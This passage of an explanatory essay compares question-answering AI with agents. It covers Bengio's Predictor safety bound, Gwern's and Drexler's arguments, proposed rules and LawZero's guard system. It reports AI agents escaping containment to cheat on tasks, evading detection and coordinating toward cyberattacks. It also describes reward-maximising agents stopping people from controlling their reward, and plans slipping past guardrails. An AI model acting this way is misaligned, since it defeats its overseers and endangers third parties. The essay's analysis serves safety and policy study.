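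The bound depends heavily on C_bad. Suppose, for illustration, that one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training. If training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the bound is 10^3 × 10^-9 = 10^-6, or one in a million. If training could multiply it by a hundred million, the bound would be 10^8 × 10^-9 = 0.1, which would allow an unacceptable one in ten chance of a dangerous Predictor.

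Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^-20000.

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. Still, errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and the share of such Predictors might be closer to one in a hundred. Training should correct that judgment if the data contradict it, and the design requires training to cover questions about safety. But if the data support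 the judgment, the error counts as an honest mistake, which the theorem does not cover.

The case for a small C_bad is that training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers bring about, so nothing steers training towards dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to expect a lower C_bad than in a system trained by reinforcement learning on real-world results. But a feature that helps a Predictor score well could still happen to make it more likely to be dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, nobody can compute C_bad or R_shell directly in practice. Testers could show that R_shell is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that it is small.

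### What the proof leaves out

The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical tests to later work. It lists requirements for the prepared data but gives no finished algorithm for turning the world's text into such data. This is a large gap because the whole argument depends on the Predictor being able to tell a claim from a fact. The proposal also avoids starting from an existing language model, so developers would have to train the Predictor from scratch, though the paper suggests that experiments with adapted language models could provide some evidence.

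Another difficulty is that a Predictor might have learned information that its answers don't reveal. The design reduces this risk by having the system output the intermediate claims behind an answer, with a probability for each, so that people can inspect its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a network has learned may never be put into sentences, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

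The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the Predictor as a component. The second exclusion affects more than robots and trading programs, because a Predictor can estimate whether a vaccine will work, but something else has to propose the vaccine. A scaffold could generate ten million plans for ending an epidemic, have the Predictor score each one, and display the best. This would be very close to the tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, and Bostrom's worry about powerful searches would apply to it. If a million of the plans are harmful and the guardrail misses one in ten thousand of those, about a hundred will get through. The plan with the highest score may well be one of them if ignoring a harm makes a plan look better. Bengio and colleagues recognise a related problem in defining harm. They write that a definition that could withstand this kind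 of pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

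## Whether agents would displace question answerers, and what a rule could do

A safe and capable question answerer does little for safety if everybody uses agents instead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicts that people will choose agents because they will be both more useful and more intelligent. If he is right, a company that offers only tools will lose customers to one that offers agents, regardless of either company's views on safety.

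### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern's economic argument starts from what people want. A driver doesn't want good directions so much as to arrive. With a tool, somebody still has to read the output, approve it and act on it, and better AI does not make that person any faster. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time spent on human review, and s is how many times faster the AI makes everything else. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1/h. Even an instantaneous AI can only double the speed if review takes half the original time, or increase it tenfold if review takes 10%.

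The law also shows why the pressure to remove the reviewer grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a health ministry needs ten hours to plan a round of vaccinations, nine for the calculations and one for an official to check them. Skipping the check would save one hour in ten, which hardly seems worth the risk. If AI then makes the calculations a hundred times faster, they take about five minutes, and skipping the check makes the whole process twelve times faster. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar across the economy, where tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, and more effort would go into automating them.

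Reviewers may eventually make decisions less accurate as well as slower. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

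Chess favours Gwern's argument because a program's bad move harms nobody. Speed also matters much less to a ministry that plans once a week than to a trading firm that competes over microseconds. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them. People can relieve some of this pressure by approving a whole plan instead of each step, though that leaves more to the system's discretion.

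### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern argues on technical grounds that a system gives better answers if it can choose what to read, compute and test. Neural networks translate better when they can focus on the relevant parts of a sentence. A medical trial that analyses results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Taking more measurements where estimates are least certain can make an experiment at least 50% more efficient than dividing the measurements equally. Reinforcement learning can teach a system to make all these choices, so he expects the best question answerers to be agents too.

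These examples have different implications for safety. A tool in Karnofsky's sense could concentrate on one part of a sentence, since doing so changes nothing outside the machine. Choosing the next patient's dose does affect the world, but a tool could recommend the dose and let a doctor decide. This would keep most of the statistical benefit and bring back the delay. The technical argument therefore adds less to the economic one than it first seems to. But it does suggest that developers of a very capable tool would be tempted to train it by rewarding results, which can produce unintended goals even in a system that only answers questions.

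Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always limit itself to communicating, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for its exploration to pay off.

The proof relies on the fact that the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set inside it. By the same reasoning, the worst option in the larger set is at least as bad, so an agent can do at least as much harm as a tool. The proof covers capability but not safety. A buyer who had to pay for accidents might reasonably prefer the tool, but wouldn't have that reason if other people bore the costs.

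### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general capability does not require a general agent. He pictured a large collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could come to cover nearly every task without any single system pursuing a broad goal. In an epidemic, one service might read the medical literature, another propose vaccines and another predict side effects, and officials would decide how to use the results.

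Drexler also had an answer to the bottleneck. He distinguished taking part in a process from guiding or monitoring it, and argued that people could guide AI research from outside its fastest loop. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. His answer seems plausible for the ministry, which could let software run ten thousand simulated trials unsupervised and still decide whom to vaccinate. It is less plausible for a trading firm or an air defence battery, where the decisions that matter come too fast for anyone to review.

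His services could do more than answer questions, however. They could include agents as one class of product, and he objected only to the idea that progress depends on agents. He also acknowledged that such services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers still needed to study how to stop a collection of services from behaving like one.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2012 Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture of general AI. The chatbots of the early 2020s fitted that picture fairly well. In 2023, contributors to the LessWrong discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* considered who had been right. One credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because economic incentives were leading people to turn these systems into agents as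 fast as possible. Another described ChatGPT as an oracle that could carry out certain instructions.

Companies began to market agents in late 2024, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). By 2026 AI could complete large technical projects. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite an OpenAI report on AI that autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them.

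Gwern correctly predicted that AI would move toward agents, but Karnofsky's picture of AI as a tool was accurate for a few years. Developers built many of the agents by giving question answerers further training and a scaffold, which is close to the conversion Tallinn worried about in 2011.

### Three things a rule could restrict

If the market favours agents, restricting AI to answering questions would require a rule. The rule could cover how developers train a system, what anyone may connect it to, or what it may do without approval.

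A rule on training would forbid developers from rewarding systems for real-world outcomes. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), writes that developers use reinforcement learning to reward current models for solving problems with checkable answers, completing tasks that involve software and people, and winning the approval of human raters. The rule would clearly cover tasks in the outside world and probably human approval, but perhaps not mathematics problems. It would also need to cover simulations, or developers could train an agent in a simulated office and then deploy it in a real one.

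Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests verifying compliance through "attested training", in which the chips produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power that went into a model. Inspectors would then know that they had the right code, but would still have to work out what behaviour it rewards.

A rule on access would keep capable models away from bank accounts, laboratory equipment and any use of the internet beyond reading pages. Inspectors could check a company's own products by examining their permissions and network logs, but customers would be much harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, with a line or two of example code for each. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At the fourth, which may use the same model, a loop carries out one step after another until the model's output ends it.

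A company that sells answers over the internet often can't tell whether a person or a scaffold will use them. Thousands of rapid questions would look suspicious. A scaffold could avoid suspicion by asking at a human pace, but it would then lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

The remaining option is to require a person's approval for each step, or for each risky one. *Position* (2025) makes a related argument that governments should regulate agents according to the sequences of actions they perform autonomously. Logs could show who approved a step and when, but not whether that person had read it. Gwern cites signs that work pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions without real scrutiny. Inspectors could test how carefully reviewers check proposals by mixing harmful ones with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers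 reject.

Such limits might prevent incidents like those Bengio described in September 2026. He wrote that over the previous few months AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection, and had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

A system that could only return text might still have planned a cyberattack, but it could not have launched one itself. Under a rule requiring approval, a member of staff would have had to approve the attack and would presumably have refused. But a system may look for ways around either limit, and some of these agents had already escaped one form of containment. Limits on action also would not stop a person from asking for a plan of attack and carrying it out.

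### Proposals from researchers

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. If an advanced system maximises its reward and people can withhold that reward, it has a strong incentive to stop people from controlling the reward. Cohen and colleagues think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a very capable system, so the rule has to apply before anyone builds one. It would still allow question answerers and agents that plan only a short way ahead. The hard part would be deciding which agents are sufficiently capable without relying on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

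Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, object only to fully autonomous agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits that people have set. They would accept agents that leave people some control. To show why human judgement matters, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

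Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives question answerers a larger role. He would reserve the toughest rules for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could show they were at fault. Developers of a "passive" system could avoid this liability by demonstrating that it was largely incapable of acting independently. This would change the choice between agents and tools, because an agent's developer would have to pay for any additional harm the agent caused.

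Aguirre would also cap computing power at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. Within those caps, he would allow general and intelligent oracles. But he admits that it may be hard to build one that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. The second option would give up most of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, which was supposed to rank possible actions.

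LawZero, which Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build the alternative, a system called Scientist AI that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. The organisation began with nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). The donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to found. In September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

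Scientist AI will first be used to guard agents. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) explains that it will estimate the probability that an action by a system such as Claude or Gemini would cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Such a guard would avoid much of the bottleneck, because it could check every step without waiting for a person. But no person would review the estimate before an action was blocked, so the guard and its scaffold would be acting on the world, if only by blocking actions. The plan also assumes that agents will remain in use.

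### Objections to a rule

One objection is that people would lose the benefits of agents. Mitchell and colleagues mention guiding a blind person through a busy staircase and defusing a bomb, tasks for which a list of options on a screen would be of little use. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer without more autonomous AI, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that people can still get most of the benefits later, but may not recover from a disaster. His argument is strong for humanity as a whole but weaker for patients who would die before a delayed cure arrived.

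Rivals may also refuse to comply. A country that confined its companies to question answerers could fall behind one that didn't, and each government may expect the other to cheat. Aguirre proposes an agreement that begins with the United States and China and relies on control of hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips for advanced AI, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. This concentration might make a cap on computing power enforceable. But the same chips can run an oracle or an agent, so counting the operations they perform doesn't show which one somebody has built.

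Caps on computation also weaken as methods improve. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate held for general AI, a model that needs 10^27 operations today would need about 10^25 in five years, since 2.5^5 is roughly 100. He acknowledges that a fixed limit would not stay useful for long at that rate.

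Open-weight models are harder to restrict to answering questions. Their developers publish the numbers that define the trained network, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, remove its safeguards and add a scaffold that lets it act as an agent. Aguirre would not exempt these models, and wants regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can. On that assumption, regulators would have to treat a sufficiently capable open-weight oracle as a potential agent. A rule meant to limit AI to answering questions would then have to restrict who may publish even a model built only for that purpose.

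### What American lawmakers and campaigners propose

None of the three main US bills on advanced AI in late 2026 would restrict AI to answering questions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A regulator could perhaps use that power to refuse to approve agents, but the requirement applies to advanced models whether they act or only answer questions.

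The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which relied on independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to favouring question answerers, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A model that takes fewer actions would expose its developer to fewer liability claims.

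Campaigners have not asked for confinement either. After a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders demanding, at a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would leave states free to go further.
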